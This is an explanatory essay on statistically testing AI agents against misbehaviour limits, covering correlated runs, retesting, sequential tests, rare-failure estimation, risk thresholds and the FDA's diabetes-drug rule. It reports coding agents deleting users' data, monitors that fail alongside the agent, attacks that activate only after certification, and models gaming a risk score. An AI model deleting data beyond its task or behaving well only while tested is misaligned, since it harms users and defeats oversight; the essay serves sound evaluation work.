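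Statisticians measure this similarity with the *intraclass correlation*, ρ. At ρ = 0, another run of the same scenario is as informative as a run of a new one. At ρ = 1, every run of a scenario has the same outcome, so repeats add nothing. With m runs per scenario, the *design effect* is the factor by which to divide the total number of runs:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

If ρ is 0.3, the design effect for 100 runs per scenario is 30.7, so the 30,000 runs are equivalent to about 977 independent runs. If the model never misbehaves in them, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1 in 326, which is more than 30 times the limit. Running each scenario a million times would barely help, because 300 scenarios with this correlation can never be equivalent to more than 1,000 independent runs.

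The effect can be even larger when the danger is concentrated in a few situations. For example, the agent described earlier destroys data in half of the 1 in 5,000 sessions that contain a trap. Its overall rate is exactly at the limit, and ρ is about 0.5. There is a 94% chance that none of the 300 scenarios contains the trap, in which case the agent will complete all 30,000 runs without a deletion. If each run used a different session, the agent would have only a 5% chance of doing so.

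Published evaluations often ignore this problem. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for comparing models, cites work by Miller showing that standard errors can be more than three times as large once the analysis accounts for repeated sampling of the same item. If the standard error is three times as large, the effective sample size is only a ninth of the apparent one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small, which would make the effective sample size between about a sixth and a third of the apparent one.

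Asking an AI grader the same question repeatedly has the same drawback. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports correlations of 0.50 to 0.93 between repeated ratings on one benchmark, depending on the model and prompt. Ten ratings provided as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. An auditor can't infer ρ for the coding agent's deletions from these figures, because they describe graders.

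A common correction is to resample whole scenarios, including all their runs, and see how much the result changes. *A Calibrated Instrument* does this with whole questions, because paraphrases of the same question aren't independent. But if there are no failures, every resample also has none, so the method can't help, and the auditor can't estimate ρ either. The safeguard then has to be part of the test design, with one run per independently drawn session and a cap on how many sessions come from the same user or project.

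Repeated runs are still useful for measuring how often a particular scenario triggers misbehavior, and for reducing random variation in a benchmark score. Bjarnason and colleagues found that an agent's score from a single run of each task could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. However, averaging more runs doesn't reduce the error from an unrepresentative set of tasks.

### Repeated chances to pass

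The 5% risk of a false pass applies to one attempt. If the developer can keep retesting an agent that is exactly at the limit, the chance of at least one pass in ten independent tries is:

1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup> ≈ 40%

The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the permitted error by the number of attempts. With ten attempts, each would have a false-pass risk of 0.5%, so the developer would need 52,981 clean runs to pass any one of them, instead of 29,956.

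If nobody knows in advance how many retests a developer will want, the rule could allow a 2.5% risk on the first attempt, 1.25% on the second, and half the previous risk on each later one, so that the total never exceeds 5%. The first attempt would require about 36,900 clean runs, and each later attempt about 6,900 more than the one before. This works only if the developer has to register each attempt before it starts. Private rehearsals don't affect the statistics if the auditor then tests the same agent on fresh sessions, but the developer must not be able to submit its best rehearsal as the official result.

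Setting limits on several behaviours doesn't require a correction for multiple testing if the agent has to pass every test. For example, if there are separate tests for deletions, leaked passwords and disabled security settings, an agent that is over any one limit has at most a 5% chance of passing that test, and so at most a 5% chance of passing overall. A correction is necessary when passing any one of several tests is enough, as when the developer can choose a definition of deletion after seeing the results.

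Requiring an agent to pass every test makes false fails more likely, as it does with a drug's co-primary endpoints. An agent with an 82% chance of passing each of ten independent tests would pass them all only 14% of the time. To have an 80% chance of passing them all, it would need about a 98% chance on each. For an agent that misbehaves at half the limit in every test, that would take roughly 380,000 runs instead of 194,400. The tester can, however, use the same runs to count several behaviours.

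Checking the results before the test is over also gives the agent extra chances to pass. Suppose the auditor passes the agent if it has made no deletions after 29,956 runs, and otherwise continues to 47,400 runs and passes it if it has made only one in total. Each rule alone has a 5% risk of a false pass, but together they give an agent at the limit a 7.6% chance of passing. Adding a third look, with two deletions allowed, raises that chance to 9.4%. An auditor who kept extending the test this way would eventually pass the agent.

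A *sequential test* allows the auditor to look after every run without increasing the risk. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, uses one that compares two possible rates. For the coding agent these could be 1 in 20,000, which the developer hopes to demonstrate, and the limit of 1 in 10,000. After each run, the auditor updates a score:

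score = (clean runs × 0.00005) − (deletions × 0.693)

The score is the logarithm of the *likelihood ratio*, which measures how much more probable the results are at the lower rate than at the limit. The agent passes when the ratio reaches 20, a score of about 3.0. For an agent at the limit, the ratio changes like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with $1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, however long the game lasts. The chance of a false pass therefore stays at or below 5%, even if the auditor checks continuously.

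An agent that never deleted anything would pass after about 59,900 runs, twice as many as in the fixed test. Each deletion would add about 13,900 runs. An agent with a deletion rate of half the limit would need about 195,000 runs on average, and one at a tenth of the limit about 70,000. The rule also needs a maximum number of runs or a score at which the agent fails, because the test could otherwise continue for a very long time.

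A sequential test can save only a limited number of runs. A formula in Singh's paper, based on 1948 work by Wald and Wolfowitz, gives the smallest average number of runs that any test could need. A test that passes an agent at half the limit 82% of the time, with a 5% risk of passing one at the limit, needs at least about 130,000 runs on average. That is a third fewer than the fixed test that permits 12 deletions. Trials often use a simpler sequential method called *error spending*, which divides the 5% risk among a few scheduled looks at the data.

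### Failures too rare to count

Some failures are so serious that a limit of 1 in 10,000 would be far too high. If the regulator set the limit for the coding agent wiping a company's entire database at 1 in 100 million sessions, the auditor would need about 300 million clean runs, which is as many sessions as all users open in a month.

Developers of driverless cars had the same problem. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) puts the death rate on US roads at about one per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were at least that safe, developers would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That distance comes from applying the rule of three to a rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would take more than 12 years to cover it.

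Kalra and Paddock's RAND report, *Driving to Safety*, found that demonstrating the reliability of self-driving cars could take hundreds of millions or even hundreds of billions of miles. It concluded that test-driving alone can't provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before release. AI developers can gather evidence faster because they can run thousands of copies of an agent at once, but they still have to pay for the runs and find enough different scenarios.

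*Importance sampling* reduces the number of runs by making failures more common and then correcting for the change. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used it to estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to a particular prompt. They made an unsafe version of the model by altering its internal activity as it ran, and sampled answers from that version. They then gave each harmful answer a weight:

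weight = probability of the answer from the original model ÷ probability of the answer from the version sampled

Harmless answers count as zero, and the average over all samples is the estimated rate. Suppose the unsafe version answers harmfully half the time, and the original is 5,000 times less likely to produce each of those answers. The original model's estimated rate is then 0.5 ÷ 5,000, or 1 in 10,000.

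The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match the estimates from ordinary sampling, and could estimate rates near 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. At that rate, an ordinary sample of 500 would contain no failures about 95% of the time. Testing only one answer per prompt can also be misleading. In the same experiments, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose its most probable next token. With random sampling and 10,000 tries for each request, it answered 74% of them harmfully at least once.

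These rates are for individual prompts, and small changes in wording can alter them greatly. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 innocent rewordings of each request. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. An auditor would therefore still need a large sample of different prompts to estimate the overall rate.

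Using the method on the coding agent would be harder. The auditor would need access to the model's weights, and Angell and colleagues tested only single replies from models that don't write out their reasoning. In longer sessions, the correction multiplies the probabilities of every step, which can make the estimate unstable. The unsafe version also has to fail in the same ways as the original. If the original deletes a home directory because of a mistake in a command, while the unsafe version mostly ignores warnings on purpose, the samples could miss the original's mistake and make the estimate too low.

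Another approach is to extrapolate from prompts that come close to causing a failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated the probability of an unwanted response to each prompt in a test set, even if the model had not actually given one. They took the ten prompts with the highest probabilities and converted each probability p to a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

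On this scale, the scores of the most dangerous prompts often lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of how rare such prompts are. The researchers fitted a line to the ten points and extended it to predict how dangerous the worst prompt would be in a much larger set, so a test of 1,000 prompts could give a forecast for 100,000.

The main experiments covered requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When the team used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all the test sizes, 72% were that close, and 34% were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of only the most dangerous ones, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

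A limit on overall misbehaviour depends more on how common dangerous prompts are than on the worst prompt. The team also forecast the share of prompts on which the probability of a telltale keyword would exceed a chosen level, such as 50%. These forecasts were off by a factor of about six or seven on average, compared with at least 2,000 for the simpler method. This is impressive for prompts that hadn't appeared in the test, but an error of that size could easily turn a fail into a pass.

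The method assumes that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues also warn that the result can depend heavily on which ten prompts happen to be the most dangerous, and that the test set may be too small to show how the worst cases behave. They checked forecasts for at most 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested, but a popular product may handle millions of times as many.

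Later tests have had mixed results. Angell and colleagues divided 7,725 reworded requests into a test set (30%) and a deployment set (70%), and found that the test set was a good predictor of the worst risks in the deployment set. But this was an easy forecast, because the deployment set was little more than twice as large as the test set.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method of Jones and colleagues on real WildChat prompts marked as toxic. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 2,050 others, and the forecast was about 60 times too low.

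Schwarzer and Niekum give two reasons why a forecast can be too low. The points may curve upwards beyond the test set instead of following a straight line, or the test set may lack a rare and much more dangerous kind of prompt. In one of their artificial tests, optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test set of 44 usually contained none, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. A line fitted to the milder prompts cannot predict how the model will respond to a different kind of attack.

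They also trained models to make the forecasts more accurate, which reduced the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in their main experiments. They caution that a model trained against a risk score may improve its score without becoming safer. Until extrapolation proves more reliable on ordinary use, a regulator could order more testing after a bad forecast, but shouldn't treat a good one as a pass.

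### A gate that certified nothing

A test can avoid every false pass by never passing anything. This happened in FleetSecGym, a simulation Singh describes in his October 2026 paper. Each of 31,000 episodes contained 16 suspected sources of attack. The assessor could identify each source as harmful, certify that its failure rate was not too high, or leave it unresolved.

Certifying a suspect required at least 23 trials, but the assessor had a limited budget and stopped after at most 13 trials of each. It therefore certified none. It identified 23,350 suspects as harmful and left 472,650 unresolved.

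Singh had required the assessor to give false assurance no more than 5% of the time and to certify harmless systems at least 80% of the time. Both rates were 0%, so the assessor met the first requirement and failed the second. The 0% rate of false assurance doesn't show that the assessor could tell safe systems from dangerous ones, because it never had enough evidence to certify either. The coding agent's test would have the same fault if the rule required 29,956 clean runs and the auditor had money for only 17,000. The rule should therefore set a minimum power as well as a maximum false-pass risk, and the auditor should check before starting that the budget is large enough to meet both.

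The paper's main result concerns an attacker who interferes with a system only after it has passed. The attacker might control some of the text that an agent reads, for example, and leave it harmless until certification. The system then behaves exactly like a safe one throughout the test, so no statistical analysis of the results can tell them apart. If certification is permanent and nobody inspects the system afterwards, the average number of extra failures is:

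extra failures = uses after certification × (rate under attack − normal rate) × chance that a safe system passes

Suppose the coding agent normally deletes data in 1 of 20,000 sessions and has an 82% chance of passing, but an attacker can raise its deletion rate to 1 in 100 after release. With 10 million sessions a day, the formula gives an average of about 82,000 extra deletions on the first day. A longer test would raise that average if it gave safe agents a better chance of passing, because the attacker's agent looks just as safe during the test.

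Singh tested this with simulated banking tasks from AgentDojo. After 48 systems had passed, he ran each one through the same four tasks twice, once with an attack and once without. He found 96 security violations in the 192 attacked tasks and none in the 191 unattacked tasks that produced a result. An outside program carried out the attacks, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would choose to behave well until certification and then change.

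In a further experiment, an attacked system committed an average of 12.00 violations over 24 tasks when nobody monitored it. Continued monitoring with a sequential test that could permanently shut the system down reduced the average to 3.81, even though the attacker knew the rule and could see the current score. Part of the reduction came from the monitored systems doing less work, as they completed only about 12 tasks on average before the test stopped them or the tasks ran out.

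## Choosing the number

The coding agent's limit of 1 in 10,000 has so far been only an example. A regulator can choose a better-justified limit by working backwards from the harm it will tolerate, or by comparing the agent with something people already accept, such as the previous model or a human programmer. A well-documented case of the second approach is the FDA's rule for diabetes drugs, which it introduced in 2008 and withdrew in 2020.

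### Working back from tolerated harm

Many unauthorised deletions do no lasting damage, because a monitor blocks the command or the user restores the files. The limit can allow for this:

limit = tolerated harmful events ÷ (sessions × chance that safeguards miss the act × chance that a missed act does harm)

Suppose the regulator tolerates one serious event a year, such as a company permanently losing its customer records. Ten million sessions a day come to 3.65 billion a year. If a monitor misses 10% of unauthorised deletions, and 1% of those it misses do serious harm, the limit is:

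1 ÷ (3,650,000,000 × 0.10 × 0.01) = 1 in 3,650,000

At the old limit of 1 in 10,000, the same assumptions would give 365 serious events a year. The new limit is 365 times stricter, and by the rule of three the auditor would need about 11 million clean runs to show that the agent meets it. That is slightly more than a day's use, but at a dollar a run it would cost $11 million. To give an agent that misbehaves at half the limit an 82% chance of passing, the test would need about 71 million runs.

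The rate in this calculation has to include attempts that the monitor blocks. A count of completed deletions already excludes those attempts, so including the monitor in the formula would count its effect twice. The equivalent limit on completed deletions is 1 in 36.5 million, which would take ten times as many runs to test. So a regulator that trusts its estimate of the monitor's miss rate can save a lot of testing by counting attempts.

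One event a year is also an average. An agent exactly at the limit would have a 37% chance of causing no serious event in a given year and a 26% chance of causing two or more. For a 90% chance of a year without a serious event, the regulator would need to set the limit at about 1 in 35 million.

The regulator must also decide what the one tolerated event covers. If ten companies sell similar agents and each may cause one serious event a year, the public could suffer ten a year. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives an example from US rocket launches. Regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which is about the same total.

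Growth in use has a similar effect. If the number of sessions rises tenfold, an agent that still meets its old limit can cause ten times as much harm. The rule should therefore include the number of sessions it is based on and require the limit to be recalculated when use exceeds that number.

### Wrong estimates and shared failures

The factors multiply, so doubling any one of them makes the limit twice as strict, and several modest errors can compound into a large one.

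| Assumption | Limit | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimates | 1 in 3.65 million | 11 million |
| Twice as many sessions | 1 in 7.3 million | 22 million |
| Monitor misses 20% instead of 10% | 1 in 7.3 million | 22 million |
| 5% of missed deletions do serious harm instead of 1% | 1 in 18.25 million | 55 million |
| All three changes | 1 in 73 million | 219 million |

The developer knows the number of sessions and can measure the monitor's miss rate by planting dangerous commands. If the monitor misses 10 of 100, its true miss rate could be from about 5% to 18%, which puts the limit between 1 in 1.8 million and 1 in 6.4 million. A cautious regulator would use the stricter figure, and the developer could then qualify for a looser limit by testing the monitor more thoroughly. The chance of serious harm is harder to estimate because nobody can experiment on customers' only copies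 of their records. The estimate has to come from past incidents, and people probably report disasters more reliably than small losses.

Even accurate averages can give the wrong limit if the safeguards tend to fail on the most harmful actions. Suppose 1% of attempted deletions would do serious harm if nothing stopped them, and the monitor misses 10% of all attempts but half of the serious ones. Then 0.5% of attempts lead to serious harm, which is five times the 0.1% found by multiplying the averages, so the limit should be 1 in 18.25 million. The monitor's overall miss rate would hardly reveal the problem, because the monitor could miss 9.6% of the harmless deletions and still average 10%.

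An agent and its monitor are quite likely to fail together when they use the same underlying model. GPT-5.6 deleted home directories while trying to set up temporary folders, and a monitor that misread the command in the same way would have allowed it. Backups can also be lost along with the originals if the agent has permission to delete both.

The multiplication is valid only if the tester measures each factor among the cases that got past the previous step. Measuring the safeguards together would be safer. The tester could build copies of customers' systems, plant deletions that would be serious in real life, and count how many get past every safeguard.

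Sessions can also fail together. A faulty update might make the agent wipe a thousand databases in one afternoon. If this happened once in a thousand years, the average would still be one database a year, but few people would consider the risk the same as losing one database every year. Koessler and colleagues report that many regulators set one limit for the risk to an individual and another for accidents that kill several people at once. A rule for the coding agent could similarly limit how many users an update reaches before the developer checks the results.

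### Tolerable risk in aviation and nuclear power

Other industries set much stricter limits than any AI developer has adopted for misbehaviour. Koessler and colleagues note that in US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely should be no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need three billion flight-hours without such a failure to demonstrate this directly. That would take a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying day and night over 340 years, so the manufacturer has to calculate the risk from the failure rates of parts and systems. The assumption about shared failures therefore matters as much for an aircraft with two engines as for an agent with a monitor and a backup.

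One serious event in 3.65 billion sessions is a lower rate than aviation's one in a billion. If each session lasted an hour, the coding agent would have to be almost four times as reliable as an aircraft, even though losing customer records is far less serious than a crash. This suggests that a limit of one event a year may be too strict for this kind of harm, or at least that the regulator should explain why it isn't.

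UK nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. Between those limits, the operator must reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). This usually means adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

A similar rule for the coding agent could ban release above 1 in 10,000 attempted deletions and require nothing further below 1 in 3.65 million. In between, the developer would have to adopt every reasonable safeguard, such as automatic backups or a confirmation before large deletions. This would help when an agent is probably safe enough but its developer can't afford 11 million test runs. Critics of ALARP call it vague and say it can encourage excessive caution and hold back innovation. A developer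 and a regulator could, for example, disagree at length about whether an extra confirmation message was worth the inconvenience.

### No worse than the previous model or a person

A *relative limit* compares the agent with something else, such as the model it would replace. The regulator might accept a new model if it deletes data no more often than the old one. The regulator then doesn't have to estimate how much harm each deletion does, provided that the new model's deletions are no more serious than the old one's.

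No finite test can prove that two models have exactly the same rate. Statisticians therefore choose a *non-inferiority margin*, the largest worsening that they are willing to accept. With a margin of 30%, the new model passes if the upper confidence bound on the ratio of its rate to the old one's is below 1.3. When both models have the same number of runs and similar rates, this bound depends on E, the total number of deletions by the two models:

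upper bound ≈ observed ratio × e<sup>3.92/√E</sup>

The 3.92 corresponds to the upper end of a two-sided 95% confidence interval, which drug trials commonly use. This bound is stricter than the one-sided 95% bound used for the coding agent's absolute limit, because an equally bad model has a 2.5% chance of passing instead of 5%.

A new model that is exactly as good as the old one has a 90% chance of meeting a bound of 1.3 if the test produces about 611 deletions. This would take about 6 million runs, split between the two models, at a deletion rate of 1 in 10,000, and more than 2 billion at a rate of 1 in 3.65 million. A relative test therefore works well for common misbehaviour but is impractical for very safe agents, which can instead pass an absolute test without any failures.

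Small declines that each pass the test can also add up. With a margin of 30% and a large enough test, a model that is 20% worse than its predecessor will almost always pass. Four such releases would double the deletion rate (1.2<sup>4</sup> ≈ 2.07), and thirteen would make it more than ten times as high. If releases came as quickly as OpenAI's GPT-5 and its first three successors, the rate could double in less than a year.

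The regulator can prevent this by comparing each new model with one fixed earlier model, or with the best model so far. The developer would have to keep that model available for testing. Adding an absolute limit would also stop the decline. The regulator would need one anyway for the first model, which has no predecessor, and for cases where the old model was already unacceptably bad.

Comparing the agent with a human programmer seems fairer to a developer whose product replaces dangerous human work. A study of how far driverless cars would need to drive to demonstrate their safety used the death rate of human drivers as its standard. But the programmers and the agent would have to do the same tasks, with the same access and the same definition of a deletion. The agent may also be given more tasks than the programmers were. Suppose programmers accidentally delete data in 1 of 5,000 tasks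 and the agent does so in 1 of 10,000. If the agent's low price leads people to give it ten times as many tasks, they will lose data five times as often, even though the agent's rate per task is half that of the programmers.

Koessler and colleagues recommend expressing increases in risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. For the coding agent, a 20% rise from 1 deletion in 10,000 sessions means 200 more deletions a day, while a 20% rise from 1 in 10 million means one more every five days. They also warn that if companies may use the risk their competitors are already creating, or soon will, as a baseline, each can justify being reckless by pointing to the others.

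### The FDA's rule for diabetes drugs

The FDA applied a relative limit to drugs for type 2 diabetes. Companies had won approval by showing that the drugs lowered blood sugar, a surrogate endpoint for the complications of diabetes. Heart disease is the leading cause of death in these patients, and several studies had raised the possibility that a drug could improve blood sugar while damaging the heart. In trials of one drug, muraglitazar, 35 of 2,374 patients died or had a heart attack or stroke, compared with 9 of 1,351 in the control groups, according to an FDA background paper (2018).

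The rule came from a dispute over rosiglitazone, a drug the FDA had approved in 1999. In May 2007 Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski published an analysis of 42 trials, estimating that the drug raised the odds of a heart attack by 43%. The 95% confidence interval ran from 3% to 98%, so the trials were compatible with anything from almost no effect to nearly double the odds. Turner (2020) recounts in *FDA's New Guidance for Industry Addressing Evaluation of the Safety* that FDA advisers voted 22 to 1 that July to keep the drug on the market. Turner took part in the dispute, telling the advisers that the analysis deserved no weight because its methods were so poor.

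The episode had exposed how little anyone knew about these drugs and the heart. A year later, a majority of another FDA panel thought it reasonable to require an upper bound between 1.2 and 1.4 on the ratio of heart risk with a new drug to the risk without it. The rule that followed in December, the FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008), set two bounds:

| Upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio | What the company could do |
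|---|---|
| 1.8 or above | Run a further safety trial before applying for approval |
| Between 1.3 and 1.8 | Win approval if the benefits justified it, then generally run another trial to show that the bound was below 1.3 |
| Below 1.3 | Win approval if the benefits justified it, generally without a further heart trial |

The bound of 1.8 meant that the trials had to rule out an 80% increase in heart risk, not that an increase that large was acceptable. The FDA also required the estimate itself to be reassuring, and said that a risk ratio of 1.5, for example, would not be, even if the upper bound was below 1.8. The lower end of the interval would then be at least 1.25, which would be strong evidence that the drug was harmful.

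Besides the numbers, the rule specified how to run the trials. An independent committee had to decide which events counted without knowing who had received the drug. The main events were heart attacks, strokes and deaths from heart disease. Companies had to include older and sicker patients, who would probably use the drug after approval and would have enough heart attacks to give a useful result. Trials would probably have to last at least two years instead of the usual three to six months. The rule was formally non-binding guidance, but the FDA could use a 2007 law to require the trial after approval.

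### What the trials found and cost

The rule produced far better evidence. For three drugs it had reviewed around the time of the rule, the FDA compared the original applications with the large trials that followed. The applications for saxagliptin, liraglutide and alogliptin had 40, 38 and 18 heart-related events, while the later trials recorded 1,222, 1,302 and 621. With 18 events split evenly between two groups of equal size, the upper bound would be about 2.5, so the data couldn't rule out more than a doubling of the risk, even for a perfectly safe drug. With 621 events, the bound would be about 1.17.

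By 2018, companies had completed eight of these trials, and none had found an increase in heart attacks, strokes and related deaths. The trials were designed to test for harm, but they also showed that some drugs reduced the risk. In 2016 the FDA approved empagliflozin for preventing deaths from heart disease in certain diabetic patients, the first time it had approved a diabetes drug for such a benefit.

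The trials also found possible harms that the limit didn't cover. More patients on saxagliptin went to hospital with heart failure, and the trials of canagliflozin found more amputations. Both drugs had passed the test on heart attacks, strokes and related deaths. A coding agent could likewise pass a test on deletions while leaking passwords, and the auditor would notice only if they also recorded behaviours that have no limit.

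This evidence was expensive. One trial with more than 14,000 diabetic patients cost nearly $250 million, according to *Registry-Based Pragmatic Trials in Heart Failure*. In Managed Healthcare Executive's *Diabetes drug delays stir controversy*, Robert Heine, head of diabetes drug development at Eli Lilly, acknowledged that the rule might double the cost of development programmes.

Meanwhile, the evidence against rosiglitazone, the drug that had prompted the rule, was weakening. The FDA had restricted its use in 2010, but researchers then re-examined the results of a large trial at the agency's request. After that, the FDA was much less worried about heart attacks. It lifted the restrictions in 2013 and ended the remaining safety programme in 2015.

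In October 2018 the FDA asked its advisers whether every new diabetes drug should still have to rule out an unacceptable heart risk, even if earlier trials had shown no sign of one. They voted 10 to 9 in favour, according to the FDA's *Summary Minutes of the Endocrinologic and Metabolic Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting* (2019). A majority wanted to replace the two steps with something simpler, and many supported a single bound before approval, such as 1.5. The close vote may exaggerate the disagreement, because some who voted no objected to the wording, and all the advisers agreed the rule needed changes.

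The FDA's *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020) withdrew the rule. The FDA explained that none of the trials had found a higher risk of the heart problems they tested for, and that its advisers wanted further trials to depend on warning signs instead of a "one-size-fits-all approach". In the draft replacement, the FDA asked for broader experience with each drug, including 4,000 patient-years of use, at least 500 patients with chronic kidney disease and at least 600 with heart disease. A company would have to rule out a particular level of risk only if there was a specific concern.

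It is hard to tell how many patients the rule protected. All eight drugs may have been safe from the start, in which case the main gain was discovering unexpected benefits. But companies may have abandoned riskier drugs because they expected them to fail, and a list of completed trials wouldn't show this. A regulator of AI would have the same difficulty if every model passed.

### A staged limit for the coding agent

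With two bounds, patients could get a promising drug before the company had finished the most expensive trial. A drug with no effect on the heart has a 90% chance of meeting a bound of 1.8 in a trial with about 122 events, a fifth of the 611 needed for the same chance of meeting a bound of 1.3. The company testing semaglutide before approval planned for at least 122 events, and its trial of 3,297 patients showed a reduction in risk.

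A developer could do the same with the coding agent. Before any release, the auditor would check that the upper bound on the rate of attempted deletions was below 1 in 100,000, which takes about 300,000 runs without an attempted deletion. The developer could then release the agent to a tenth of its users, who would open a million sessions a day. After 11 days without an attempted deletion, the agent would meet the limit of 1 in 3.65 million, and the developer could release it to everyone.

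If the agent's true rate were 1 in 100,000, it would attempt about 110 deletions in those 11 days. On the original estimates, the monitor would miss 11 of them, and the chance of a serious event would be roughly one in ten. The auditor would probably see the first attempts within hours, so the developer could withdraw the agent long before the 11 days ended. This speed makes a staged limit more attractive for AI than for drugs, where patients in one of the large trials took saxagliptin or a placebo for about two years.

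AI developers also have a disadvantage, because they replace their products much more often than drug makers do. Most of the FDA's advisers in 2018 thought that a good result for one drug should not automatically count for others of the same type, since nobody knew why some of these drugs protected the heart. Similarly, a developer can't assume that a new model will misbehave as rarely as the last one. Each release would need its own two stages of testing, although a developer that had passed many times might reasonably face a smaller first test.

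### The debate over numerical risk thresholds

Koessler and colleagues define a *risk threshold* as a limit on the estimated likelihood and severity of harm, such as a limit on how much an AI system may increase the chance that terrorists obtain a biological weapon. A misbehaviour limit instead applies to something the model does before anyone is hurt. The formula for the coding agent converts a risk threshold of one serious event a year into a rate of misbehaviour that testers can measure.

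Koessler and colleagues give several reasons for setting risk thresholds, besides stopping companies from deciding what is acceptable after seeing the result. Using the same unit for different dangers helps a company spend its safety budget sensibly. A company that measures both cyberattacks and biological weapons in expected deaths can see whether it is tolerating much more risk from one than from the other. A threshold also leaves the developer free to find the cheapest way of meeting it, which matters because today's best safeguard may soon be obsolete.

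Koessler and colleagues think the main objection to risk thresholds is that the risk estimates are uncertain. AI has caused few large accidents from which to calculate rates, and researchers don't understand well why models fail. A company could also choose favourable assumptions and present the result with unjustified precision. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions but not determine them. Companies would use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, which are easier to test, and then rely mainly on those.

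That is sensible advice for biological weapons, where almost every step of the calculation is a guess. It is less convincing for the coding agent, whose developer can count deletions, test the monitor and study past losses. The regulator can also handle uncertainty by using the pessimistic end of each estimate. This approach soon fails for catastrophic loss of control, because the pessimistic end of a guess may be a million times worse than the optimistic end. Similarly, no calculation could have shown whether xAI's former limit of 1 in 2 on lying was strict enough.

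To make it harder for companies to produce conveniently low estimates, Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different experts about different steps. For a biological attack, one group could estimate how much the model helps with planning, another how much it helps with obtaining materials, and so on. This would make it harder for one optimistic expert to decide the outcome. But if the steps are related, multiplying the separate answers could make the total far too low, as with the coding agent and its monitor. Someone who has obtained the materials is probably also better than average at using them, so each group should assume the earlier steps have succeeded.

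Another objection is that acceptable risk is a political choice that no calculation can settle. The thresholds governments have chosen support this. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the acceptable probability ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year, depending on the country and the industry. Most regulators seem to have copied their numbers from each other. The maritime industry is an exception, but it used aviation figures to work out how much benefit should outweigh one death, and it measured benefit by company revenue. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI because it may not reflect the value of a scientific discovery or the losses of people who never used the product.

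Koessler and colleagues reply that companies already make this choice whenever they release a model. If a developer releases the coding agent without a limit, it has still accepted some number of lost databases, and the customers who will lose them had no say. A regulator setting the number can hold a public consultation, as US nuclear regulators did, and can give extra protection to people who need it, as with the stricter limits US oil and gas facilities must meet near schools and hospitals. The number will still be partly arbitrary. The FDA's bound of 1.3 was in the middle of a range its advisers found reasonable, and ten years later many advisers were content with 1.5. But companies knew what they had to show, and anyone could argue for a different number.

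### Stricter limits for more capable models

The same misbehaviour can do more damage when the model has more ability or wider access. For the coding agent, this changes the chance that a missed deletion does serious harm. If the number of sessions and the monitor's miss rate stay the same, the limits might look like this:

| What the agent can reach | Chance that a missed deletion does serious harm | Limit on attempted deletions |
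|---|---|---|
| One project folder | 0.1% | 1 in 365,000 |
| The user's whole computer | 1% | 1 in 3.65 million |
| A company's live databases | 10% | 1 in 36.5 million |

A more capable agent may change the other factors too. People will probably use it more, and its mistakes may be harder for a monitor to recognise. A developer that kept the old limit for such an agent would accept more harm, even if the misbehaviour rate stayed the same.

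The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm to the public. In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Vanschoren (2025) proposes a *dual trigger* for identifying these models. One trigger is a high level of general capability, and the other is a demonstrated tendency to cause particular harms, such as helping with cyberattacks or manipulating people.

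To keep costs down, every model would first get a cheap capability test and quick checks for manipulation and loss of control. The expensive safety tests would be only for models that exceeded a capability threshold, showed a warning sign or would be used in a sensitive field such as medicine. A group of experts would choose the thresholds, and Vanschoren suggests updating the tests about every six months.

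An outside expert wrote the proposal, and it doesn't represent the Commission's position. Its two triggers identify models that need closer supervision, so a model that set off both could still go on sale. Vanschoren recommends combining the two kinds of evidence but also warns that a model of modest general ability can be dangerous, so it isn't entirely clear whether a model would need to set off both triggers.

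Applying a release limit only to agents with both high capability and broad access would be a mistake. A fairly weak coding agent can wipe a database if it has the password, and a capability requirement might exempt it from the test that would have revealed the problem. The regulator could instead require every agent to meet a basic limit and set stricter limits based on capability and access. An agent confined to one project folder would then need about 1.1 million clean runs, while one with access to live databases would need about 110 million, unless its developer improved the monitor or restricted what the agent could delete.

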